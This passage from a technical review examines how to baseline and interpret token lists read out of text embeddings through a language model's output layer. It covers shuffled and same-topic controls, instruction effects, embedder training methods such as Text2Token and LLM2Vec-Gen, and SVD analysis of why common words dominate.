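A shuffled baseline compares each token list with a different text from the same collection. If $\pi(s)$ is the text that replaces $s$, the shuffled share is

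$$\text{Share}_{\text{shuffled}}@K = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \frac{|A_s^K \cap T_{\pi(s)}|}{K}$$

Shuffling keeps everything the lists share with the whole collection, such as common words, punctuation, a standard format or a shared subject. It removes only the link between each list and its own text.

Let $a_t$ be the fraction of lists that contain token $t$, and $f_t$ the fraction of texts that contain it. Over many shufflings of a large collection, the shuffled share approaches

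$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_t a_t f_t$$

For the fixed list, $a_t$ is 1 for ten tokens and 0 for the rest, so the shuffled share equals the real share and the difference is zero. When the list varies with the text, a token raises the difference only if it appears in both a text and that text's list more often than would be expected from its frequency in each.

A small version of this comparison can be done by hand with the lists that Nie and colleagues printed. The table shows which of the top ten tokens for their sentence about a video game's music exactly match words in that sentence, in the one about national product, and in the one about theme parks.

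| Source of the list | Video-game sentence | National-product sentence | Theme-park sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, the backbone | 4 (in, the, to, as) | 2 (the, to) | 2 (and, a) |
| SGPT, trained on labelled sentence pairs | 2 (Persian, music) | 0 | 0 |

The backbone has four matches in the right sentence and an average of two in the wrong ones, so both models are two matches above their baseline. If we ignore capitals and word endings, GPT-Neo has 4 matches in the right sentence and 3 and 2 in the wrong ones, while SGPT has 4, 0 and 0. The embedder is then four matches above its baseline and the backbone one and a half. Three sentences are too few to settle which model keeps more words, but they show that a baseline can reverse a comparison.

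Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran this control on a related readout. They asked the language model DeepSeek V3 for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon, and put a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They then read the hidden states at the dots through the output layer and gave the top 50 tokens to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guessed the two numbers. On the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly, both numbers were among Sonnet's first five guesses 91.8% of the time and among its first ten 93.0% of the time. When Sonnet received the token list from another question of the same type, these rates fell to zero and 0.4%, so it was not succeeding by guessing common answers.

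Another of their tasks is closer to an overlap count, because it needs no second model. DeepSeek V3 solved small systems of equations, and Brauer and colleagues checked whether an intermediate value was among the top five number tokens. This was true in 94.8% of 1,824 cases, and in 1.3% after they swapped the lists.

### Same topic, different words

Beating a shuffled baseline shows that a list depends on its own text, but not that it depends on the text's words. A passage about parrots will probably share more words with its own list than with the list for a passage about tax law, even if the embedding encodes only the topic.

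Brauer and colleagues also tested how large this difference can be. They replaced the two correct numbers in each list from the atomic-number task with random ones and left the other tokens unchanged. Sonnet still put both correct numbers in its first two guesses 39.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the full lists. The remaining tokens included element names and pieces of them, which point to the numbers. The shuffled control, which used a list from another question, had given a rate of zero for the same two guesses, at least with ten dots, so it did not measure how much Sonnet could guess from these clues.

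For text embeddings, the corresponding step is to compare each list with another text on the same topic. If the list for one passage about what parrots eat matches a second passage on the subject almost as well as it matches the first, most of the matches come from the topic. Any additional matches with the first passage reflect something specific to it, but this may be its content, such as mangoes instead of seeds, rather than its choice of words.

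A paraphrase keeps the content of a sentence but changes the words. If one version uses "film" and the other "movie", the overlap rate should count only the words that differ, since the shared ones can't distinguish between the versions. Both versions need a readout, because on the "movie" version alone, an embedder that always lists "movie" and never "film" would get the same perfect score as one whose list follows the wording. Across both versions, the first embedder would average one half, the same as random guessing, while the second would match both.

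### The model before training

The most direct baseline for an embedder is its own backbone, read with the same pooling. It shows how many matches come from the original language model, including those that arise because it was trained to predict the next word. An embedder with no more matches than its backbone may still keep the words of its input, because the backbone's hidden states may contain them too.

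Measuring overlap in a model with random weights shows whether the design of the network produces overlap before any learning. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so part of a token's input vector can reach the end of the model. Some models use the same matrix for input and output, and in these the leftover input vector alone can give the source token a high score.

### Function words, word endings and length

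Researchers can delete function words and punctuation from both the list and the text before counting. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues did this in *What Are You Token About?* (2022) when they examined DPR, a retriever built on BERT. Deletion removes "the" and "of", but not content words that are common in a particular collection, such as "patient" in medical records.

A more flexible approach uses the model's own average. When An and colleagues built training targets, they averaged the token probabilities from many texts to get a common distribution $\overline Q$. They then compared each text's distribution $Q$ with it:

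$$\hat y_t = \frac{Q(t)}{Q(t) + \overline Q(t)}$$

A token with a probability of 0.02 both in this text and on average gets a score of 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.004 in this text and 0.0001 on average gets 0.98, although the first token is five times as likely in this text. About 10,000 texts are enough to estimate the common distribution, since using more made little difference to the performance of the resulting embedders.

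This kind of correction can also remove real content. Brauer and colleagues subtracted the average over all questions before ranking tokens. With dots between question and answer, this raised the rate at which Sonnet's first two guesses contained both atomic numbers from 73.8% to 82.4%. But when they replaced the dots with a counting sequence, subtraction lowered the rate for the first ten guesses of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 90.6% to 79.1%. Digits were now common to all the questions, and some were also correct answers. In a collection of music reviews, subtraction would also lower the ranking of "music", even for reviews that use the word.

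Matching by stem or lemma makes accidental matches easier as well as real ones, so the baseline has to use the same rule. For one set of lists, Brauer and colleagues counted a success if the top number tokens included the sum or came within one of either atomic number. This happened in 98.4% of cases, and they estimated the chance rate for this loose criterion at 11%.

A longer text is likely to match more tokens from any list. If a text has 300 distinct tokens instead of 30, the chance that it contains at least one of ten random tokens rises from 0.9% to 9%. Both of Nie and colleagues' alignment rates differed between the short sentences of SNLI and the longer documents of MS MARCO. Rates from different collections therefore can't be compared directly. Within a collection, shuffling only among texts of similar length controls for this effect.

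*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same principle to a different problem. It trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.284 with a Llama model and 0.263 with a Qwen model.

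### Words that come from the prompt

Many embedders put an instruction or a template around the text, and words from this added text can appear in the readout. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec the sentence "I really enjoyed the movie last night" with an instruction to classify its emotion as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise. The top five tokens were three forms of "joy", plus "happiness" and "Love". Ignoring capitals and spaces, four of the five are words from the instruction, and none is from the sentence. Those four count as matches only if the set of source tokens includes the instruction.

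A sensible way to count overlap is to exclude the instruction from the source tokens and also read out embeddings of the instruction paired with unrelated texts. Tokens that appear with every text come from the instruction alone, while others depend on both the instruction and the text. When the sentence said that the writer did not enjoy the movie, the list changed to forms of "sad" and "disappointed", plus "anger". The instruction supplied some of these words, and the text affected which ranked high.

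### A chance-corrected score

Once we have a baseline, we can express the result as the fraction of the possible improvement that the list achieves. If $o$ is the observed share and $b$ the baseline share, the corrected score is

$$S = \frac{o - b}{1 - b}$$

This score is 0 when the list does no better than the baseline, 1 when every token matches, and negative when the list does worse than the baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, scores prediction errors in the same way, as one minus the ratio of the error on the real data to the error on randomly permuted data. It averages the permuted result over ten repetitions, which is also good practice for shuffled baselines.

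The following figures are invented as an illustration.

| List | Share@10 in its own text | Share@10 in shuffled texts | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten commonest tokens | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Backbone | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Embedder | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The uncorrected shares are nearly equal, and the backbone's is the highest. The corrected scores differ clearly among the three lists, but they still depend on the choice of baseline. If other texts on the same topic matched 0.25 of the embedder's tokens, the embedder's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.31.

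For short texts, the highest share the text allows should replace the 1 in the denominator. With six distinct tokens and a list of ten, the denominator becomes $0.6 - b$. The correction also works badly for Hit@10, because a small change in the baseline changes the score a great deal. If the observed rate is 0.99, a baseline of 0.97 gives a score of 0.67 and a baseline of 0.98 gives 0.50.

### Control tasks for probes

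Probing has a related problem, because a probe can memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a task with random answers. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a check on whether high accuracy comes from the representation or from the probe.

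For word identity, however, selectivity is hard to interpret. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on the hidden states of 25 models to identify the dictionary form of a word, for example "walk" for "walked". In early layers of the English models, linear probes were right 80–100% of the time, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy mainly to surface correlations. But high accuracy on their control task could also be a sign that the word is present, because the task gives every word form a random label, and a probe can learn those labels easily if the hidden state identifies the word form.

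*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes this weakness in general terms and questions the assumption that the score on a control task with random labels depends only on the probe. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that the method itself learned little.

A vocabulary readout has no trained probe that could memorize answers, so a shuffled baseline takes the place of the control task. Decoders trained to recover words from embeddings need both.

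### What the published counts include

Nie and colleagues report one of these baselines in full, the backbone with the same pooling. They also repeat the count on collections of shorter and longer texts. They don't compare their rates with a common-token list, shuffled texts, texts on the same topic or paraphrases. They also don't remove function words from the rates, although their separate analysis of word classes partly addresses this. An and colleagues report no baseline for their count.

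Ram and colleagues exclude function words and punctuation and compare DPR with BERT, the model it was trained from. They look for words that a question shares with the passage that answers it, but don't measure how often the same word lists match the wrong passage. In *FLiP*, Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) compare their trained decoder with simpler decoders. That comparison shows which decoder recovers more words, but not how many a guess based on word frequency would get right.

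The backbone comparison supports the claim that embedding training changes which words appear in the readout. Showing that embeddings keep the particular words of their texts requires at least a same-topic baseline and preferably paraphrases, and none of these overlap counts is reported with either. The shuffled baseline would be the easiest to add, since it only requires pairing the existing token lists with different texts.

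## How training data, instructions and training goals change the words read out

Reading the same text before and after changing one thing about an embedder avoids part of the baseline problem. A fixed list of common words would be the same both times, so any difference between the two readouts comes from the change. Published comparisons of this kind vary the training data, the instruction before the text, or the training goal.

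### Two kinds of training data

Nie and colleagues gave the sentences "I like apples" and "I dislike apples" to both of their SGPT embedders. One was trained on labelled sentence pairs (natural language inference, or NLI, data) and the other on MS MARCO search data. When a word appears twice in the table, one token has a leading space and the other doesn't.

| Embedder | Top five for "I like apples" | Top five for "I dislike apples" | Similarity of the two embeddings |
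|---|---|---|---|
| SGPT (NLI) | apple, apples, Apple, apple, Apple | dislike, disliked, hate, hates, apple | 0.419 |
| SGPT (MS MARCO) | apple, Apple, Apple, apple, liking | dislike, Apple, disliked, apple, Apple | 0.816 |

For the second sentence, the words read out from the NLI embedder are mostly about disliking, while those from the MS MARCO embedder are about both disliking and apples. Nie and colleagues attribute this to what counts as a match in each dataset. In NLI data, the two sentences would be a contradiction, and contrastive training can push the embeddings of contradictory sentences apart. In search, a page about disliking apples can be relevant to a query about liking them.

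Counting exact matches would not show the difference. The NLI embedder has one exact match for each sentence, and the MS MARCO embedder has none for the first and one for the second.

The similarities are hard to compare because the two embedders may not use the same scale. If the MS MARCO embedder gave 0.7 to unrelated sentences, 0.816 would mean little. A third sentence, such as "I like pears", would allow a comparison within each embedder. The model names also suggest that the embedders differ in more than their training data, contrary to what Nie and colleagues write. The MS MARCO version's name ends in "specb-bitfit", where "specb" stands for special brackets around queries and documents, and "bitfit" for a method that trains only the model's bias terms. The NLI version's name has neither label.

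The same two embedders also differ on the sentence about a video game's music. The MS MARCO embedder's first token is "Ubisoft", and its list includes "WOOD", the end of the composer's surname, Chatwood, in capitals. The NLI embedder's list has neither. The difference makes sense because names often determine which passage answers a search query, but this is only one sentence.

### An instruction to classify emotion

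To test the effect of an instruction, Nie and colleagues kept the embedder fixed and read three sentences with LLM2Vec:

- A: "I really enjoyed the movie last night."
- B: "I didn't enjoy the movie last night at all."
- C: "I had a great time watching the film this afternoon."

Without an instruction, all three lists are mostly film words. With the instruction to classify emotion, the lists for A and C change to words for joy and the list for B changes to words for sadness. The order of the similarities also reverses.

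| Pair | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same occasion, opposite feelings) | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| A and C (different occasions, same feeling) | 0.718 | 0.829 |

Almost all of the reversal comes from A and C moving closer together. The similarity of A and B falls by only 0.007, although their lists of top five tokens change completely, from sharing four tokens without the instruction to sharing none with it. If the top tokens represented most of what the vectors contain, this change should have moved A and B much further apart. The instruction may hide some of the separation, since adding the same words to two texts tends to make their embeddings more alike.

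### Larger tests of instructions

Both examples are single cases that the researchers made up as illustrations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, IntentEmotion, in *Answer is All You Need*. Each item has three messages. The second has the same intent as the first but a different emotion, and the third has the same emotion as the first but a different intent. The first message's embedding should be closer to the second's when the instruction is about intent, and closer to the third's when it is about emotion.

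An embedder that ignores the instruction gives the same order both times, so it is right exactly once per item. If it is right about intent in a fraction $p$ of the items, it is right about emotion in $1-p$. Peng and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which in this case is

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{p + (1-p)} = 2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

An embedder can therefore score up to 50 out of 100 without using the instruction. Instructor, an embedder trained to use instructions, scored 47.96.

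Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages*, later used the same test on larger embedders. E5-Mistral scored 48.84 and GritLM 39.30. Their table lists LLM2Vec at 51.66, but it gives BGE-Large, a much smaller encoder, the same scores as LLM2Vec on this test and a clustering test, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The emotion example therefore has no reliable large-scale check for the embedder it used.

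Newer embedders can do much better. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) scores the test on a scale where 100 means ignoring the question and 200 means always following it. The smallest Qwen3 Embedding model scored 190 with instructions. How well an embedder follows instructions can also depend on which aspect of the text is relevant. GritLM had the best score in Tsai and colleagues' table, 79.25, for grouping news articles by topic under one instruction and by location under another.

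These tests measure similarity, not which tokens come out. Tsai and colleagues examined the tokens for the sentence "Why is it so hard to track down this card?" Their embedder, GIRCSE, generates up to 20 extra steps after the text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token and feeds the weighted average of the token vectors back in as the next input. After the last step, it averages the hidden states of the generated steps. They collected the top 30 tokens at each step and listed the most frequent.

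In the first five steps, the lists for an "intention" instruction and an "emotion" instruction were nearly the same, and both included "why", "hard", "track" and "card". Later steps added "seek", "elusive" and "inquiry" for intention, and "frustrating" and "struggle" for emotion. The source words stayed in the lists throughout, whereas in the LLM2Vec example the emotion words replaced the film words, perhaps because a list of five tokens has no room for both.

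### Training an embedder to predict words

The original finding was that good embeddings give high scores to a text's key words. Text2Token, the training method that An and colleagues propose, is based on the converse idea that training an embedder to give these words high scores might produce good embeddings.

The method computes a text's vocabulary readout as probabilities $Q(t)$ and compares these with a target distribution $P(t)$, which says how much probability each token $t$ should have. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal:

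$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Text2Token keeps the unembedding matrix fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the embedding. Unlike the contrastive loss, this loss uses the vocabulary directly, and the method needs no pairs of matching texts. Text2Token trains its embedder to produce readable word lists, so those lists are not independent evidence that embeddings keep words.

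In the first 500 training steps, the targets come from the text's own words. Each word gets a TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in this text but rare in the collection. Words other than nouns, proper nouns and adjectives get a score of zero. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the next 200 steps, the targets come from the unmodified backbone's readout of the text, after the correction for tokens that are probable in every text. A softmax with a temperature of 0.0001 puts nearly all the probability on the few highest-scoring tokens. These targets can include related words that the text doesn't contain.

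The printed formulas probably don't match exactly what An and colleagues ran. With the usual definition of term frequency, a noun that makes up 2% of a text and occurs in one text in a thousand has a TF-IDF score of about 0.14. The softmax then gives it only 15% more probability than a word that isn't in the text, so the real targets must be sharper. The second stage has a similar problem. If $r$ is a token's probability in this text divided by its average probability, the correction An and colleagues chose is $r/(1+r)$, and one they rejected is $\log r$. Both increase with $r$, so they must rank the tokens in the same order. But in the paper's example, a passage about corrupted Excel files, the chosen formula ranks "corruption" and "Excel" first, while the rejected one ranks "a" and a full stop first.

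Training still changed the lists as intended. For the text about gold in Ballarat, the top ten tokens of the unmodified Mistral backbone included "in", "and", "to" and a comma. After training, they included "Gold", "Victoria", "Victorian" and "Melbourne". The text doesn't mention Victoria, the Australian state where Ballarat is, or Melbourne, the state's capital.

An and colleagues tested the embedders on the 41 tasks of the English Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). They compared Text2Token with the version of LLM2Vec trained contrastively on unlabelled text. The table gives the best Text2Token variant for each backbone.

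| Tasks | Llama3-8B: LLM2Vec | Llama3-8B: Text2Token | Mistral-7B: LLM2Vec | Mistral-7B: Text2Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 22.35 | 41.57 | 31.05 | 38.12 |
| Clustering | 44.99 | 51.51 | 40.74 | 49.08 |
| Classification | 76.25 | 70.98 | 75.72 | 74.22 |
| Sentence similarity | 75.55 | 72.86 | 78.24 | 73.93 |
| All 41 tasks | 53.29 | 55.25 | 53.94 | 55.10 |

Text2Token is better at retrieval and clustering, where a text's key words are a good guide to which documents belong together, but worse at sentence similarity, where two sentences can share their nouns and still differ in meaning.

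The average advantage is small and depends on the variant. An and colleagues tried four combinations of attention and pooling for each of two backbones, and only three of the eight variants beat LLM2Vec. All three used last-token pooling with the PromptEOL prompt, which improves embeddings even without training. The comparison doesn't include an untrained PromptEOL embedder, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the prompt.

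Ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, show that using both stages works better than using either alone. The order of the stages made almost no difference for Llama3-8B with last-token pooling (61.57 against 61.58 on a subset of the tasks). It mattered more for Mistral-7B with last-token pooling, which scored 59.96 when starting with the targets from the text and 55.99 when starting with those from the backbone.

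Which words become readable also matters. An and colleagues tested an embedder trained to give equal probability to every token in its input, including function words. That goal is close to maximizing the Local Alignment Rate, yet the embedder averaged only 40.16 with Llama3-8B and 42.16 with Mistral-7B. Its designers intended this training to prepare the model for contrastive training, which may partly explain the low scores. Still, the result gives no reason to think that embeddings improve as more source words become readable.

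### Training an embedder to represent an answer

Peng and colleagues' own embedder, InBedder, treats the instruction as a question about the text and embeds the expected answer. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" give the same answer to "Do they love animals?" but different answers to "What animals do they love?" They fine-tuned language models on about 200,000 questions with short answers and used the hidden state that predicts the answer's first token as the embedding. InBedder scored 89.68 on IntentEmotion, but Tsai and colleagues found that it averaged only 12.50 on MTEB's retrieval tasks, where E5-Mistral scored 57.62.

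BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, train embeddings to represent the response that a language model would give to its input. The method has four steps:

1. The language model writes a response to each of 160,000 questions and requests.
2. An unsupervised LLM2Vec embedder with the same backbone turns each response into a vector, which serves as the target.
3. The researchers append ten new trainable tokens to each request. Small added networks transform the hidden states at these tokens, and averaging the results gives the embedding.
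4. Training moves the embedding towards the target. It also requires the unmodified language model to reproduce the response from the transformed states at the ten tokens.

Training changes only the new tokens and the small networks. Afterward, the method embeds a request without generating the response.

BehnamGhader and colleagues applied the backbone's output layer to the hidden states at the ten tokens. For a question about where polar bears live and what their habitat is, they report the tokens "Arctic", "snow", "ice", "habitats", "bears" and "polar". Only "bears" and "polar" exactly match words in the question. "Arctic" isn't in the question but is part of the correct answer. An overlap rate for this embedder should therefore compare the tokens with the response as well as the question, so that "Arctic" doesn't count as a miss. This rate can't be calculated from the published lists,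 because the researchers selected the meaningful tokens from the top five at each position.

The embeddings perform well even though the source words are missing. With Qwen-3-8B as the backbone, LLM2Vec-Gen averaged 61.9 on MTEB, compared with 56.8 for the LLM2Vec embedder that supplied its targets and 65.7 for LLM2Vec trained with labelled data. Its gain over the target embedder was large on sentence similarity (79.7 against 72.6) but negligible on retrieval (43.3 against 42.7), and with Qwen-3-4B retrieval fell from 41.1 to 39.8. BehnamGhader and colleagues suggest that embeddings of the response may miss some of the word matches that raise scores on ordinary retrieval tests.

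An embedding can also represent the wrong answer. One test question was which streaming service showed the series based on the film *Snatch*. When the researchers turned the Qwen-3-4B embedding back into text, the result was about *Doctor Who*. The text kept the topic, British television, but lost the title, which can seriously harm retrieval.

An ablation shows that an embedding can be good without being readable. The Qwen-3-4B version trained without the requirement to reproduce the response scored 67.5 on a ten-task subset of MTEB, almost the same as the full method's 67.9. But the text decoded from it was a valid continuation of the request in at most 1% of cases, compared with 81–83% for the full method. The score fell to 43.1 when the model was trained with only that requirement and no target vector, so training for readability alone doesn't make an embedding good.

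### Emphasis or deletion

An instruction can replace film words with words for joy at the top of the list even if the embedding still encodes the film, because the list ranks tokens against one another. Suppose "movie" has a score of 3 and "joy" a score of 1, and the instruction adds 3 to the score of "joy" without affecting "movie". The top token changes from "movie" to "joy", but the score of "movie" is still 3. If several words for joy rise together, they can push "movie" out of the top five. Nie and colleagues report only the top five tokens, so "movie" could rank sixth or thousands of places lower.

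In a more direct test, *Lend Me Your Eyes* changes which words of a text an embedder emphasizes without giving it the instruction. Luo and Chatziafratis give a language model the text followed by a question and record its attention to each word of the text at the point where the answer would begin. They then multiply the embedder's weights for those words by the recorded attention weights. In an embedder with mean pooling, this changes the pooling weights but leaves the hidden states unchanged. The new weights alone could change the top tokens of a readout, because pooling applies the same weights to the vocabulary scores at each position as to the hidden states.

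They applied this to New York Times articles, using a question about where the news happened. Before the change, the embeddings did not group well by location, but a linear probe trained on them could identify the country with 94–96% accuracy. After it, the score for grouping by location was 15 to 27 points higher, while the probe's accuracy had changed by at most one point. The original embeddings already contained the location, and the new weights made it count for more in the similarities.

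Emphasis can also affect what a probe recovers. In another collection, each text is a sentence of about 30 words with one marked name, and the task is to identify what type of thing it refers to. Giving the relevant words more weight raised the probe's accuracy by 3 to 11 points. With equal weights, the name contributed only a small share of the average, and some of the information about it was hard to extract. Increasing the weight of some words reduces the weight of the rest, so a strong emphasis on joy could make the film harder to recover as well as less prominent.

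*LLM2Vec-Gen* also tests whether embeddings of a language model's responses all turn into the same refusal when the model refuses every harmful request. BehnamGhader and colleagues embedded 520 harmful requests, once with an instruction to answer them and once with an instruction to repeat them. The average similarity between requests was 0.668 with the instruction to answer and 0.613 with the instruction to repeat, while identical embeddings would have scored 1. The embeddings therefore kept some differences between the requests, although this doesn't show that they kept the exact words.

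None of these experiments tests LLM2Vec on the film sentences. LLM2Vec receives the instruction together with the text and lets attention run in both directions, so the instruction can change the hidden states themselves, not just their weights, and could remove information in ways that Luo and Chatziafratis's method cannot. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) describes probing as measuring what a representation makes accessible to a particular kind of predictor. By that standard, the changed list shows that the film words are less accessible to the output layer. Finding out whether they are gone would require reporting the scores and ranks of the displaced words and training a decoder to recover "movie" or "film" from embeddings made with the instruction.

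## Removing directions from the embedding: why common words crowd the list

A prompt or extra training changes an embedding's token list by changing what the model computes. Simple arithmetic on the finished vector can also change the list. Subtracting the right part of a backbone's embedding before the readout replaces words like "the" with words about the text. Nie et al. and Wu et al. both did this, but they used different methods to choose what to subtract.

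### Two sets of directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a set of perpendicular directions for a matrix. Each direction has a singular value, which measures the size of its effect, though what counts as an effect depends on the matrix. The directions are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

If the rows of the matrix are the embeddings of many texts, the top direction $e_1$ is the one that maximizes the sum of the embeddings' squared projections onto it. The next direction, $e_2$, maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to $e_1$, and so on. Statisticians call these directions principal components, though they usually subtract the average vector first.

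For the unembedding matrix $W$, the top direction $v_1$ is the one in which a vector of length one produces the largest token scores overall, and the last direction $v_d$ is the one in which it produces the smallest. The decomposition splits the scores of an embedding $h$ into separate contributions:

$$W h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\, a_i$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the singular value, and $a_i$ is a fixed pattern of scores over the whole vocabulary. One pattern might be positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. A pattern's contribution depends on $\sigma_i$ and on how far the embedding extends along $v_i$.

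The main directions of the embeddings and those of the unembedding matrix can be completely different. Suppose three texts have the invented embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0), and the unembedding matrix has the rows (0.1, 0) for "the", (0, 4) for "whale" and (0, −4) for "tax". The main direction of the embeddings is the first axis, with a singular value of 17.3, even though all three texts have the same value there. The main direction of the matrix is the second axis, with a singular value of 5.7, compared with 0.1 for the first. The largest component of the embeddings therefore adds only 1 to the score of "the" and nothing to the other two scores.

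### A component that all texts share

Backbone embeddings of unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions, and so have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the vectors as crowding into a narrow cone.

We can write each embedding as a shared vector plus a part specific to the text, $h_s = \mu + r_s$. If $\mu$ has length 3, and the specific parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to $\mu$ and to one another, any two embeddings have a cosine of 9/10. Without $\mu$, the cosine would be zero. The shared vector also adds the same amount, $u_t \cdot \mu$, to the score of token $t$ for every text, so the tokens for which this amount is large crowd every list.

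The tokens on the list tend to be common because the last layer of a backbone prepares a prediction of the next token, and common words are a safe guess. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that as Pythia-410M's predictions become less certain, they move closer to the token frequencies in its training text. They also found individual units in the last layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

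*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a similar effect in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models. In the last layer, attention copies common tokens from the first position, and the rest of the layer pushes the hidden state towards an "average" token. Suppressing both effects in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the right answer to questions about capital cities from 5.53% to 25.93%. An embedding pooled from the last layer includes this push towards common words.

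Removing such a component is an older idea than these embedders. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath showed in 2018 that word vectors share an average direction and a few top principal components, which reflect word frequency rather than meaning. Subtracting them improved the vectors' performance on other tasks. But anisotropy isn't simply a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite later work showing, for example, that vectors can't always be both perfectly evenly spread and clustered.

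### Shifting the first principal component

Nie and colleagues applied SVD to the backbone embeddings of their Wikipedia texts. They then measured how far, on average, the embedder's vectors had moved along each direction:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} (h'_s - h_s)\cdot e_j$$

where $h_s$ is the backbone's embedding of text $s$ and $h'_s$ is the embedder's. For six of the eight embedders, the main change was a large decrease along $e_1$.

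GritLM and the untrained LLaMA with PromptEOL did not show the decrease along $e_1$. GritLM showed a small increase, which Nie and colleagues attribute to its training on next-token prediction alongside the contrastive loss. They suggest that LLaMA was an exception because it is a weak embedder without training. That is doubtful, because OPT, also untrained and given the same prompt, did show the decrease. GritLM is a bigger problem for their account. Its list for the sentence about national product includes "payments", "income" and "world", so an embedder can bring key words to the top without a decrease along $e_1$.

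The measure also limits the conclusion because it averages signed changes, so opposite changes in different texts cancel out. The average embedding moved mainly along $e_1$, but individual embeddings may have changed a great deal in other directions. Merely shortening all the vectors would leave every token list unchanged but produce a similar result, because their average lies mostly along $e_1$.

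To connect the change with the lists, Nie and colleagues split each embedding into its first component and the rest:

$$h = (e_1 \cdot h)\,e_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{d} (e_j \cdot h)\,e_j$$

Each token's score splits in the same way. For the paper's example sentence, about the film *Making a Killing*, the first component of GPT-Neo's embedding contributed much more to the scores of uninformative tokens than to those of meaningful ones. The invented scores below, for a text about glaciers, illustrate the effect.

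| Token | Score from the first component | Score from the rest | Total | Total with the first component cut to a tenth | Total with the first component reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 1.1 | −8.8 |
| of | 8.5 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.95 | −8.4 |
| glacier | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ice | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| XHR | −3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

Reducing the first component to a tenth of its size moves "glacier" and "ice" to the top of the list. Reversing the component overcorrects and puts a rare word fragment first.

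Nie and colleagues added $\lambda e_1$ to the backbone's embedding, with $\lambda$ set to 0.95, 1 or 1.05 times the measured change $\delta_1$. For the sentence about the film, more meaningful words then rose to the top of GPT-Neo's list. Three other pairs of backbone and embedder gave the same overall result, though the effect varied in strength.

The shift is the same for every text, which makes this stronger evidence than it may seem. For two texts $s$ and $r$,

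$$u_t\cdot(h_s + \lambda e_1) - u_t\cdot(h_r + \lambda e_1) = u_t\cdot h_s - u_t\cdot h_r$$

The shift can't give "glacier" a higher score for one text than for another unless the backbone had already done so. If the shifted lists differ in ways that fit their texts, the information must already have been in the backbone's embeddings, although some of it may come from predictions of the next word. Nie and colleagues likewise hypothesize that the original embeddings already favour the key words but that the first component hides them.

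The shifted vector gives a better list but is still a worse embedding than a trained one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot match existing embedders by adjusting only the first component, and that they can't explain why pretraining produces such a space. Geometry explains part of the gap, because adding the same vector to all embeddings changes the cosines between them but not the distances. Contrastive training can also change which texts are near each other.

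### Common words in the unembedding matrix

Wu and colleagues instead looked for common words in the unembedding matrix. They started from $\hat h$, the vector they had constructed from token frequencies, and took it to represent the "average" token. They credit the idea to Lv and colleagues, who represent the average token with a different vector, the mean of the matrix's rows weighted by token frequency.

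Wu and colleagues then removed one direction $v_i$ at a time from $\hat h$ and measured the relative change in the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the changes were largest for the directions with the largest and smallest singular values, which they call the edge spectrum.

Other studies support the finding for the largest singular values. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the unembedding matrix of LLaMA 2 has one singular value much larger than the rest, and that the corresponding direction closely tracks token frequency. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) ranked tokens by their value in the top pattern $a_1$. For GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-ranked tokens were punctuation marks and words such as "and", "the" and "to".

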